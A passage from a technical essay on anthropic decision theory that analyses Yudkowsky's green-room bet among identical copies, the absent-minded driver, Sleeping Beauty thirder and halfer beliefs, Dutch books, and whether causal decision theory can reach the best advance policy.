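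$$\frac{P(\text{heads}\mid\text{green, decisive})}{P(\text{tails}\mid\text{green, decisive})}=\frac{0.9\,p^{17}}{0.1\,p}=9p^{16}$$

The expected value of saying yes, compared with saying no, is

$$E(p)=0.9\times 12\,p^{17}-0.1\times 52\,p$$

| Chance that each of the others says yes | Probability of heads if you are decisive | Value of your yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | $5.60 |
| 99% | 88% | $3.96 |
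| 95% | 80% | −$0.42 |
| 90% | 63% | −$2.88 |
| 50% | 0.01% | −$2.60 |
| 0% | undefined | $0 |

It is much harder to get 17 people to agree than one. So unless the others are almost certain to say yes, being decisive is evidence that only one other person has a green ball, which means the coin landed tails. You should say yes only if $p$ is above about 95.5%.

Now suppose that the experimenter draws one person at random from those with green balls and follows that person's answer. After heads, your answer has a 1 in 18 chance of being the one that counts. After tails, the chance is 1 in 2. The odds of heads, given that you have a green ball and that your answer counts, are

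$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1/18}{1/2}=1$$

If your answer counts, the probability of heads is back to 50% and a yes is worth −$20, so you should say no. If the experimenter draws someone else, the result is the same whatever you say, so you can ignore that case. With the same change to Psy-Kosh's charity game, a decider's answer has a 1 in 9 chance of counting after tails and is certain to count after heads. Given that it counts, the odds are again even, and nay is worth $700 while yea is worth $550. With a random draw, the difference-making rule agrees with the advance plan, whatever you expect the others to say.

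Identical copies don't care how the experimenter combines their answers. They all say the same thing, so the result is the same if the bet requires a yes from everyone, if one yes is enough, or if the experimenter draws one answer. But the rule's advice in a green room changes:

| What the bet requires | If the others would all say yes | If the others would all say no |
|---|---|---|
| A yes from everyone asked | Heads is 90% likely, so say yes | You are never decisive |
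| A yes from anyone asked | You are never decisive | Heads is 90% likely, so say yes |
| A yes from one person drawn at random | Heads is 50% likely, so say no | Heads is 50% likely, so say no |

In the middle row, if you alone follow the advice and say yes whenever you see green, the bet goes ahead in half of all games, and the group gains $2.80 per game on average. If everyone follows it, the group loses $20 per game.

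### Why one refusal makes things worse

Suppose you know that the other 19 people will say yes if they draw green balls. In the discussion of his post, Neal shows that refusing to join them would make the group's average loss larger, even though the bet loses money.

| Your ball and the toss | Probability | Result if you would say yes | Result if you would say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, heads | 45% | $12 | $0 |
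| Green, tails | 5% | −$52 | $0 |
| Red, heads | 5% | $12 | $12 |
| Red, tails | 45% | −$52 | −$52 |
| Average | | −$20 | −$22.80 |

You can stop the bet only when you have a green ball, and in those cases the bet is usually good. Most of the losses come when you have a red ball and can't stop it. A unanimous yes therefore passes the single-change test, and if each person expects the others to say yes, then under the difference-making rule each should say yes too, even though they would lose nothing if they all said no.

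If two people always refuse and the rest say yes, the average loss is about $20.90, which is still worse than if nobody refused. With three refusals, it falls to about $18.60. The group is better off only if at least three people change their answers, so testing one change at a time cannot reveal the improvement.

A unanimous no also passes the test. At least two people always have green balls, so your yes changes nothing if the others all say no. Occasional mistakes eliminated the bad equilibrium in the committee of five, but they don't here. A comment on Ape in the coat's post works this out for people who follow their policy 99% of the time. A decisive person should say no if the others nearly always say no, because she can then be almost certain of tails, but should still say yes if they nearly always say yes.

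Yudkowsky had suggested helping causal theorists by adding a rule that everyone loses $50 if the answers conflict. A lone dissenter would then cost the group $1,000. This penalty strengthens the case for whichever answer people already expect from the others, and it does so equally for yes and no.

### Whether the others must answer as you do

Neal thinks that the original argument goes wrong by treating everyone with a green ball as one person making one decision. The expected $5.60 depends on everyone with a green ball saying yes, but you control only your own answer. If the group has agreed to say no, you should expect the others to keep to the agreement. Your yes would then gain nothing, so you have no reason to change your mind after seeing your ball.

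This is a good answer to whether ordinary people would break their agreement, but it gives them no positive reason to keep it, since yes and no are worth the same to someone who is sure that the others will say no. It also doesn't help a group whose members expect each other to say yes. Neal accepts that someone in such a group should say yes too.

He is right that people with the same evidence don't have to give the same answer, and he shows that this can be an advantage. With the payoffs reversed, a unanimous yes is worth $20 on average. The group can raise that to $21.09 if each person with a green ball uses a private random device and says yes about 95.5% of the time. The average rises because the bet now pays when only two people have green balls, and two people are more likely to both say yes than eighteen are to all say yes. Identical copies couldn't do this, because their devices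 would all give the same result.

For identical copies, $p$ can only be 0 or 1. Neal considers this unrealistic and doubts that anyone would have reason to run the same program twice on the same inputs, except as a precaution against faulty hardware. Ape in the coat replied that Neal had solved a more convenient problem, since the puzzle is about what people should do, not what they might do. Neal's doubts are a reason not to apply the example carelessly to real groups, but they don't settle what a copy in a green room should say.

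### Counting the same evidence twice

A common diagnosis is that the $5.60 calculation counts something twice. Imagine two games, one with heads and one with tails, in which everyone with a green ball says yes. The group wins $12 and loses $52, an average of −$20 per game. Now ask each person with a green ball what their yes achieved. Eighteen people claim the $12 and two people claim the $52 loss:

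$$\frac{18\times 12-2\times 52}{20}=5.60$$

The group won the $12 only once, but it appears in the average eighteen times. The 90% already gives more weight to heads because more people have green balls in that case. If each person with a green ball also takes credit for the whole result, the calculation exaggerates the gains from heads.

The same thing can happen when each person has a separate bet. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), where EDT stands for evidential decision theory, discusses an example from Paul Christiano. You think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true. You check it with a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculator displays "true". It seems obvious that you should now bet on the statement at odds of up to 99 to 1.

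But suppose the universe is so large that it contains many copies of you, each with a calculator, and you care about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see the same display as you and will bet as you do, compared with only 1% if it is false. An evidential theorist who counts all their bets will therefore see 99 times as much at stake if the statement is true. Multiplying this by the calculator's 99 to 1 odds gives 9,801 to 1, so the evidential theorist will bet as if the statement were 99.99% certain. Christiano concludes that evidential theorists should not update their beliefs before they calculate expected utility.

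*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects this conclusion. It argues that your evidence affects how likely each possibility is, while your connection with the copies affects how much follows from your choice, and that you may use both because they are different considerations. You should commit in advance to refusing a bad bet if you can, but if you haven't, you have no reason to decide as though you were still planning before the toss. The post also argues that your beliefs shouldn't depend on your decision theory or on how much you care about your copies.

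That last point is convincing. It would be strange to change your mind about a coin because you had become more selfish. The evidence is also as valuable as it seems, provided only one person acts on it. Suppose the ten people in the charity game agree that if Ann is a decider, all the deciders will say yea, and otherwise they will all say nay. (Imagine that some signal tells the others whether Ann is a decider.) The expected donation is then

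$$0.5\times 910+0.5\times 700=805$$

which is $105 more than if they always said nay. Ann's being a decider is good evidence of tails. But there is always some decider, and if each of them treats their own position as Ann's, the expected donation falls to $550.

So the post successfully defends the 90%, but is less convincing about the yes that follows. People who take its advice in the green-room case will lose an average of $20 per game, even though they all want the same thing, none of them has a false belief, and they would all have committed to saying no if given the chance.

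### Dividing the responsibility

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that you could keep the 90% and take credit only for your share of the result. After heads you are one of 18 people responsible, and after tails you are one of two. Saying yes is then worth

$$0.9\times\frac{12}{18}-0.1\times\frac{52}{2}=0.6-2.6=-2$$

so you should say no. In the charity game, a decider's share of a unanimous yea is 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and a decider's share of a unanimous nay is 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. Nay is better, as it was in the advance plan.

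This agreement is not a coincidence. Let $n(s)$ be the number of people the experimenter asks in state $s$, let $\bar n$ be its average, and let $V(s)$ be the total result. If everyone has the same chance of being asked, then learning that you are one of those asked changes the probability of $s$ from $P(s)$ to $P(s)\,n(s)/\bar n$. When you divide the result by $n(s)$, the number of people cancels:

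$$\sum_s \frac{P(s)\,n(s)}{\bar n}\times\frac{V(s)}{n(s)}=\frac{1}{\bar n}\sum_s P(s)\,V(s)$$

This leaves the value of the advance plan divided by a constant. The constant is 10 in the green-room case, which is why −20 became −2, and 5 in the charity game.

The random draw works for the same reason. A 1 in 18 chance of deciding the whole result has the same expected value as deciding an eighteenth of it for certain. In *Correlated decision making*, Stuart Armstrong also divides the return among the decisions needed to produce it. He applies his framework to duplicates, to a forgetful person at different times, and to a predictor's model of you.

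Yudkowsky disliked Bostrom's suggestion, and it does fit awkwardly with a bet that any one person can veto, because if your refusal would stop the bet, you seem responsible for all of it. The method also leads to bad decisions when the other answers don't depend on yours, which is a more serious problem. If the other 19 people were replaced with machines that always say yes, your refusal would cost the group $2.80 per game on average, as in Neal's calculation. But dividing the result by the number of players with green balls would still give −$2, so you would refuse.

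To get the right answer with the machines, you have to take full credit, which gives $5.60. You therefore divide by the number of people whose answers vary with yours, which can be smaller than the number the experimenter asks. Dividing responsibility is a convenient way to do the calculation once you know whose answers vary with yours, but you can't use it to find that out.

### "I see green" and "someone sees green"

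Ape in the coat leaves the result undivided and uses a different probability. I might have seen red, so my seeing green is evidence about the coin, and it makes heads 90% likely. But somebody sees green in every game, so the fact that somebody does is no evidence, and the probability of heads given that fact alone is 50%. The collective bet always depends on whoever sees green, and Ape in the coat calls such a person the Decider. The Decider sees green by definition, and so learns nothing about the coin from it.

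The post adds a private bet to show that both numbers are useful. Each person guesses how the coin landed, winning $10 for a correct guess and losing $10 for a wrong one. Someone who sees green should guess heads, because that guess is right 90% of the time and wins $8 on average. The same person should use 50% for the collective bet and refuse it. Anyone who uses one probability for both bets will do worse in one of them.

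Neal complains that this gives one person two probabilities for the same event. Ape in the coat correctly answers that the probabilities are conditional on different facts. But when you know that you see green, you also know that someone does. Normally you should use everything you know, so you need a reason to set aside the more specific fact when you consider the collective bet.

Copies should use 50% because a copy in a green room cannot say yes unless all the others in green rooms do too. The kind of bet can't be the reason, because with 19 machines that always say yes, the collective bet has the same payoffs and still depends on whoever sees green, yet you should use 90%. The distinction between "I" and "someone" correctly identifies the probability to use with the advance plan, but the advance plan is relevant because the copies' answers are linked.

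### Starting from the link

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) builds a theory around this link. He defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. Two copies who share a belief about how their answers are linked will reason in the same way and answer alike. Their belief is therefore self-confirming if they expect to answer alike, and false if they expect to give opposite answers.

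An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities that an outsider would assign to the possible worlds. The agent doesn't need to calculate how likely it is to be one copy or another.

In the green-room case, an outsider gives heads a probability of 50%. The copies accept that all those in green rooms will answer alike, so they compare −$20 for yes with $0 for no, and say no. The same method works for the private guesses. If everyone who sees green guesses heads, 18 people win $10 after heads and two people lose $10 after tails, so the total from those guesses is worth

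$$0.5\times 18\times 10-0.5\times 2\times 10=80$$

and they should guess heads. They would accept odds of up to 9 to 1, exactly as if they thought heads 90% likely. The theory therefore needs only one probability for both bets. The number of copies affects the private guesses because each copy has a separate bet, whereas the collective bet has one total however many people say yes. For the calculator, the same approach gives odds of 99 to 1.

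The right decision depends heavily on what the copies want. Armstrong illustrates this with a philosopher who must bet on whether the universe is small, with one copy of him in it, or large, with a trillion trillion copies. An outsider thinks the two equally likely. If the philosopher cares about the total winnings of all his copies, he should bet on the large universe at odds of up to a trillion trillion to one, because so many copies would win. Under Armstrong's theory, a selfish philosopher should accept only even odds, because he benefits from at most one win.

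Selfishness would also change Yudkowsky's original case. A copy who knows that her room is green and cares only about her own money gains $1 from a unanimous yes, whichever way the coin landed, at the expense of the copies in red rooms. This gives her a motive to abandon a plan she would have supported before she knew her colour, but that is an ordinary conflict of interest. The puzzle remains in Neal's version, where the group shares the total equally and no copy has this motive.

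Armstrong presents his theory as a practical proposal and doesn't claim it is the ideal decision theory. He grants that a causal theorist who is already one of the copies has no reason to accept the linking, since accepting it doesn't affect what the others do. But a common ancestor of all the copies would want them all to accept it.

Copies might never have had an ancestor who could plan for them. Armstrong argues that this doesn't change what they should do, because how a problem came about is irrelevant. If two problems have the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both. To support this, he imagines a copy who has forgotten everything before the experiment. Someone offers to sell her back those memories for long enough to make the decision. It seems that she shouldn't pay, because nothing she remembered would help her decide.

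*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* implies instead that copies who never had a chance to commit themselves should take the bet, while a copy who remembered making a binding commitment should refuse it. For copies who all want the same thing, Armstrong's view is more plausible. A memory of having planned would give a copy no new information about the coin, the rooms or what the others want, and even without that memory she can work out that a policy of saying yes loses $20 on average.

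## Changing one answer or changing the policy

One forgetful person can be in the same position as a group of copies. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar who is planning her trip home. The first exit on the highway leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to her, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If she passes both, she will have to sleep at a motel, which is worth 1. She can't tell the exits apart, and when she reaches one she won't remember whether she has already passed another.

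If she has to choose one definite answer in the bar, she should plan to continue at every intersection, because that gets her to the motel, whereas planning to exit gets her to the disastrous area. When she reaches an intersection, she is equally likely to be at the first or the second, since her plan takes her through both. Exiting therefore seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice as much as the motel, so she decides to exit. But she would have reasoned the same way at the first intersection, so she exits there and gets 0.

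Her mistake resembles that of the two copies in Schwarz's game. She compared exiting with continuing at one intersection while assuming that she continues at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that nothing has happened to justify a change of plan. Her preferences are the same, and she knew in the bar that she would reach an intersection. If she notices that she would have exited at the first intersection, she must conclude that she is there now and should continue, and the argument starts again.

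She can do better by randomising. If she continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, she gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so the policy is worth

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

The expected payoff is highest at $p=2/3$, where it is 4/3. Schwarz's game has the same expected payoff curve if the copies can randomise independently. If each chooses option 2 with probability $p$, they choose differently with probability $2p(1-p)$, for a payoff of 2, and both choose option 2 with probability $p^2$, for a payoff of 1.

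The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a model that explains the match. It treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. If exactly one of them would exit, the payoff is 0 or 4 depending on who acts first, an average of 2, as in Schwarz's table. Replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) doubt that anybody would think of the trip this way. They also note that Gilboa's agents have an additional equilibrium, in which one always exits and the other always continues. It is worth 2, but a driver who can't tell the intersections apart can't carry it out.

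### Which of her answers should change

A coin doesn't remove the conflict by itself. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3. On average she reaches the first intersection once per trip and the second two thirds of a time, so three out of every five intersections she reaches are the first. At an intersection, she is therefore 60% confident that it is the first. If she could now choose a new $p$ for the rest of the trip, it would be worth

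$$0.6\,(4p-3p^2)+0.4\,(4-3p)$$

which is highest at $p=1/3$. She expects 1.8 from the new policy and only 1.6 from the old one. The only policy she would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. In the bar that policy is worth about 1.19, less than the 1.25 she could get by tossing a fair coin.

The calculation changes her answer at this intersection and any later one, but not an answer she has already given. If she is at the second intersection, she assumes she got past the first, even though a lower $p$ would have made that less likely. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Savage's theory requires states that don't depend on the act, and that "being at the second intersection" depends on what she does at the first. She makes the same mistake as the student, who ignores how his choice affects his chance of passing.

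In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and at an intersection, but deny that there is any paradox. They think she can decide only what to do at the intersection where she is, so she should hold her answer at the other one fixed.

Suppose she continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. If she exits now, she expects 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If she continues from the first intersection, she gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2. If she continues from the second, she gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. No single change would help, so the best plan passes the single-change test.

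Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, arrives at the original plan by a different argument. He assumes that if the driver revises her policy, she does so at the first intersection she reaches. When she revises, she can then be certain that she is at the first intersection, so the value of a new policy is again $4p-3p^2$. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that if she can infer where she is from wanting to change the plan, she should also be able to infer something from being content with it. Halpern's assumption gives the right answer here, but it is hard to see why a driver who keeps her plan should rule out being at the second intersection.

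### Thirders and halfers

The 60% in these calculations depends on how a person should form self-locating beliefs. The philosopher Adam Elga made the question famous in 2000 with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember the first awakening. The problem is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes up.

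Thirders say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Halfers say 1/2, because Beauty knew that she would wake up whichever way the coin landed and has learned nothing about the toss.

The same two approaches apply to the driver. A thirder counts intersections, so the probability that she is at the first one is $1/(1+p)$. A halfer gives each possible trip the probability it had in the bar, then divides that probability equally among the intersections on the trip, so the probability that she is at the first one is $1-p/2$. For a driver who continues with probability 2/3, the thirder's answer is 60% and the halfer's is about 67%. Piccione and Rubinstein defined both rules and used the thirder one, but said they had no firm view on which was right.

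### One change and the slope of the policy

A thirder's gain from changing one answer is proportional to the slope of the curve that gives the value of each policy. The best plan left a thirder exactly indifferent because that slope is zero there.

To see why, treat the two intersections separately. At the first, continuing gives her $4(1-p)+p=4-3p$, while exiting gives her 0. At the second, continuing gives her 1 and exiting gives her 4, a difference of −3, but she reaches it only with probability $p$. If she raises her probability of continuing by a small amount at both, the value of the policy changes by that amount times

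$$(4-3p)+p\times(-3)=4-6p$$

which is the slope of $4p-3p^2$. When a thirder considers changing only her present answer, she adds up the same two terms. The only difference is that her weights are probabilities, so she divides by the average number of intersections per trip, $1+p$:

$$\text{gain from continuing}=\frac{4-6p}{1+p}$$

The result is general. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove it for any finite decision problem with one forgetful player. For two acts, it is

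$$V'(p)=N(p)\times G(p)$$

where $N$ is the average number of times the player faces the choice and $G$ is a thirder's expected gain from changing one answer from the second act to the first. A small change in a policy rarely changes two answers on the same trip. If the driver raises $p$ by one percentage point, about one answer in a hundred changes, so the effect on the policy is almost the same as adding up the effects of single changes.

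The best policy therefore always passes the single-change test for a thirder who can randomise. If the policy is best at some $p$ between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero and no single change gains anything. If it is best at 0 or 1, the curve may still be rising towards that end, and then a single change would do harm. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this in 1997. Jessica Taylor showed in a 2016 forum post that the same is true of agents without memory in a broad class of environments.

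McLennan's theorem about voters with a common interest is easier to prove if each voter may follow a different strategy. Suppose the best plan failed the test, so that one voter could do better by switching. Since everyone wants the same thing, the switch would help the whole group, which contradicts the assumption that the plan was the best. This proof fails when everyone must follow the same policy, because the group couldn't have chosen a plan in which only one voter switches. The slope gives the missing step, since a switch that helps when one voter makes it would also help if everyone became slightly more likely to make it.

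The best plan doesn't always pass the test. Without a coin, the driver's best plan is to continue, and it fails. Aumann and colleagues consider that case uninteresting, but Piccione and Rubinstein see no reason why a rational person must have a coin. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board found that a best plan can also fail when the person's information doesn't divide the decision points into separate groups. For example, the driver might recognise the first intersection when she is there but be unable to rule it out at the second.

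In a 2008 draft, *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz makes the stronger claim that no policy would meet Aumann and colleagues' conditions if the first exit led to a motel worth 1. This is wrong. The value of a policy would be $1+3p-3p^2$ and its slope $3-6p$, which is zero at $p=1/2$, so continuing half the time passes the test. Another of his objections is better. A driver who is sure that she continues with probability 2/3 at any intersection is indifferent between all her options, so the test gives her no reason to choose 2/3, and it is unclear how she could be so sure that she will.

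Piccione and Rubinstein object to the test's assumption that the driver's other answer stays fixed when she changes this one. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make her think that changing her answer now is no evidence about what she will do in identical circumstances later. Holding the other answer fixed is a convenient way to check a policy, but it may not accurately describe what would happen if she changed her mind.

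### Bad policies that also pass

The slope can be zero at a low point too. In the green-room case, let each person who sees green say yes with probability $p$, independently of the others. After heads, 18 people must agree to win $12. After tails, two must agree to lose $52. The policy is worth

$$V(p)=6p^{18}-26p^2$$

and its slope is $108p^{17}-52p$. The experimenter asks ten people on average, so the value of one person's yes is a tenth of the slope.

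| Chance that each says yes | Value of the policy | Slope | Value of one person's yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| 50% | −$6.50 | −26.0 | −$2.60 |
| 90% | −$20.16 | −28.8 | −$2.88 |
| 95.5% | −$21.09 | 0 | $0 |
| 100% | −$20 | 56 | $5.60 |

Three policies pass the test. One is the best available, and another, at about 95.5%, is the worst of all. At that point each person is indifferent between yes and no, because it is the threshold at which yes becomes the better answer. The group is unlikely to stay there, since a small change in either direction gives everyone a reason to go further in that direction.

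A unanimous yes is more stable. The $5.60 that made it tempting is a tenth of the slope at $p=1$, and it is accurate for small changes. If everyone became slightly less likely to say yes, the group would lose more money. To reach the better policy of saying no, the group would have to pass through policies worse than a unanimous yes. Identical copies can't adopt those intermediate policies, since they all say yes or all say no. They have only −$20 and $0 to compare, and they can't tell which is larger from the slope at $p=1$.

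On the committee of five, the policy in the middle is better than those at the ends. Suppose each of the four uninformed members votes B with probability $q$. The slope of their chance of a correct decision is

$$12q(1-q)(0.3-q)$$

so policies with $q$ equal to 0, 0.3 or 1 all pass. They lead to the right decision 70%, 74.6% and 30% of the time. If everyone votes A, the slope is zero even though a better policy is close by, because one vote for B changes nothing and it takes two to help.

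Tewolde and colleagues prove that the policies a causal thirder could keep are exactly those that meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Every maximum meets these conditions, but so do some other points. One can therefore look for such a policy by starting with any policy and repeatedly making small changes that improve it. The result may be a poor policy, but finding the best one can be much harder. That problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

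### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

The slope result applies to people who have thirder beliefs and change one answer at a time. An evidential theorist treats her choice as evidence of what she does in every identical situation, so she changes all those answers together. She therefore needs beliefs other than thirder ones for her choices to match the advance plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry have a simple example in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997). A passenger has a 50% chance of stopping at the first of two intersections. If she goes on, she has a 50% chance of stopping at the second, and otherwise she reaches the end. At each intersection she can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if she reaches the end, and she can't tell the intersections apart. If she buys whenever she can, she makes

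$$\tfrac12\times(-30)+\tfrac14\times(-60)+\tfrac14\times140=5$$

so buying is a good policy. A thirder gives herself a one in three chance of reaching the end and values a ticket at $3.33, so she buys it under causal theory. A halfer puts the chance at only one in four and thinks that a ticket loses $5, so under causal theory she refuses. But an evidential halfer assumes that she buys a ticket at every intersection she reaches. Her calculation is then the one above, and she buys.

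An evidential thirder also buys, but expects to make $16.67. Her beliefs already give more weight to trips with two intersections, and she then counts both tickets on those trips as well. The copies in green rooms who each took credit for the whole $12 made the same mistake.

This mistake can also change the decision. Schwarz calculates that an evidential thirder driving home expects

$$\frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p}$$

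from a policy of continuing with probability $p$. This is highest at about 0.53. With halfer beliefs, her expectation is $4p-3p^2$, as it was in the bar. All four combinations lead to reasonable policies in this case, but only two of them lead to the best one:

| | Thirder beliefs | Halfer beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: change only this answer | Continue 66.7%, worth 1.333 | Continue 74.3%, worth 1.316 |
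| Evidential: change every answer | Continue 52.8%, worth 1.275 | Continue 66.7%, worth 1.333 |

Schwarz concluded that halfers face no paradox, which is true of evidential halfers. But a causal halfer who planned to continue with probability 2/3 would value continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, and so would abandon the plan.

Of the two successful combinations, the evidential halfer's has the stricter test. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2022 that the best policy always passes this test, and that every policy that passes it also passes the causal thirder's. But a policy can pass the evidential halfer's test without being the best, and it can pass the causal thirder's test without passing the evidential halfer's. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses L, C or R in one situation and X or Y in another. She may face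 the first situation twice without remembering the first time. She gets 5 if she chooses L, then R, then X, and 1 if she chooses R and then Y. Anything else is worth 0.

A policy of C and X is worth 0. It passes the causal test because the player would need both an L and an R to get the 5, and changing a single choice can't give her both. An evidential halfer would reject it in favour of choosing L and R half the time each, which is worth 5/4. But an evidential halfer could still be stuck with R and Y, which is worth only 1, because she would have to change what she does in both situations to improve on it, and her test only considers changing one at a time. The causal and evidential tests agree if no situation can occur twice on the same path through the game.

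The weaker test has one advantage when other people are involved, which is that every finite game has an equilibrium under it, as *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves. Under the stronger test, there may be none. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a footballer taking a penalty who chooses a direction before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. If the goalkeeper is equally likely to jump either way, she does better by always choosing left than by randomising. But then the goalkeeper should jump left, and she should switch to right, so no pair of strategies is stable if she can change both choices together. If she can change only one choice at a time, randomising both is stable, because either direction is equally likely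 to match the other choice.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Philosophers have tried to settle which beliefs are right by designing Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes one against halfers, which he credits to Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty can make a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes up, she can make another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer thinks both bets are fair, and would accept them if the bookmaker added a few pennies. If the coin lands heads, she wins 10 and loses 15. If it lands tails, she wins 15 but loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way.

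The philosophers Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that this works only on causal halfers. An evidential halfer knows that if she accepts the second bet and the coin landed tails, she accepts it on both days. She therefore expects to lose 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 and turns the bet down.

Evidential thirders have the opposite problem. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* presents a bet of this kind adapted from the philosopher R. A. Briggs. Apart from a few added pennies, the Sunday bet wins Beauty 15 on heads and loses her 15 on tails, and the bet offered at each awakening loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. An evidential thirder values the second bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0, so she takes it for the added pennies and loses about 5 whichever way the coin lands. Conitzer reports that Briggs proved causal thirders and evidential halfers safe from all such bets. Causal thirders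 multiply only the probability of a world by the number of awakenings in it, and evidential halfers multiply only the stakes, whereas evidential thirders multiply both.

Conitzer then shows that evidential halfers are safe only if Beauty always has the same information when she wakes up. In his example, she wakes up on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour from Monday's. Before the experiment, she can make a bet that wins 22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses 20 otherwise. Each time she wakes up in a white or black room, but never in a grey one, she can make a bet that loses 24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins 9 otherwise.

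Suppose she wakes up in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that the chance of grey is now 1/3. White and black are perfectly symmetrical, so an evidential theorist takes accepting the bet here as strong evidence that she accepts it in a black room too. She values it at

$$\tfrac23\times18-\tfrac13\times24=4$$

and accepts. But a policy of always accepting loses 3 on average, and both bets together lose 2 for certain. Conitzer explains that accepting the bet in a black room costs her money only if she wakes up in a black room and then a grey one, and she has ruled that out by seeing white. She counts her winnings in black rooms without her losses there. A causal theorist ignores what happens in black rooms, values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and refuses.

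In each of these examples, the Sunday bet is only a hedge. Without it, a policy of taking the repeated bet would still lose 5 on average in Hitchcock's example and in the one adapted from Briggs, and 3 in Conitzer's. The hedge makes the loss the same however the coins land. Someone who has already rejected the requirement to agree with the advance plan therefore learns little from the loss being certain.

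*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the requirement here, as it does in the case of the copies in green rooms. It adds that evidential theorists who don't update also face a sure loss in Conitzer's example, so avoiding sure losses isn't a consistent reason to stop updating. I agree, and because of this and Briggs's result, I doubt that we can use sure-loss bets to tell whether halfers or thirders are right about the coin.

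Causal thirders can also accept bets that together guarantee a loss. The explanation of Briggs's result assumes that each awakening has its own bet, so the payoffs add up. In the green-room bet, however, the payoff depends on everyone's answers. Suppose the twenty people first accept a fair bet that costs the group $32 on heads and pays it $32 on tails. If each then expects the others to say yes to the green-room bet, they all say yes. The group loses $20 whether the coin lands heads (12 − 32) or tails (−52 + 32), even though everyone has the right probabilities and passes the single-change test.

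*Against Self-Location* (2024) goes further, arguing that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign purely self-locating probabilities and that, for practical purposes, they only encode a person's goals. The driver's case gives this some support, since a thirder and a halfer can both carry out the best policy if each has the right decision theory. But it doesn't show that neither probability is correct. Two people can also make the same bet when one has a mistaken belief and the other makes a calculation error that offsets the difference.

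### Rescuing causal theory with different beliefs

If the best plan always passes the causal thirder's test, a causal theorist might be able to follow it in other problems too, by changing her beliefs about where she is. Neal used this idea for predictors that simulate the chooser. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how widely it applies to causal decision theory (CDT) in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

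They begin with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. Taking one box is then worth $750,000 in advance and taking both is worth $251,000. The predictor could achieve this accuracy by tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates you and copies your choice. You make one choice after heads and two after tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder therefore gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, where taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, and 2/3 to being the real chooser, where it costs $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is

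$$\tfrac13\times1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac23\times1{,}000\approx332{,}667$$

You make 1.5 choices on average, and 1.5 times this gain is $499,000, exactly the difference between the two policies in advance.

Other people's answers can depend on yours in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to answer twice without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

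$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3$$

Dorothea can think of each of Theodora's answers as the result of running three simulations of Dorothea, then following their majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder should be only 1/7 confident that she is the real Dorothea.

With the payoffs in the paper, Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19. A causal theorist with these beliefs could follow that policy, but she could also defect every time, which passes the test too and is worth about 2.08. Changing her beliefs makes the best policy acceptable to her but doesn't ensure that she will choose it.

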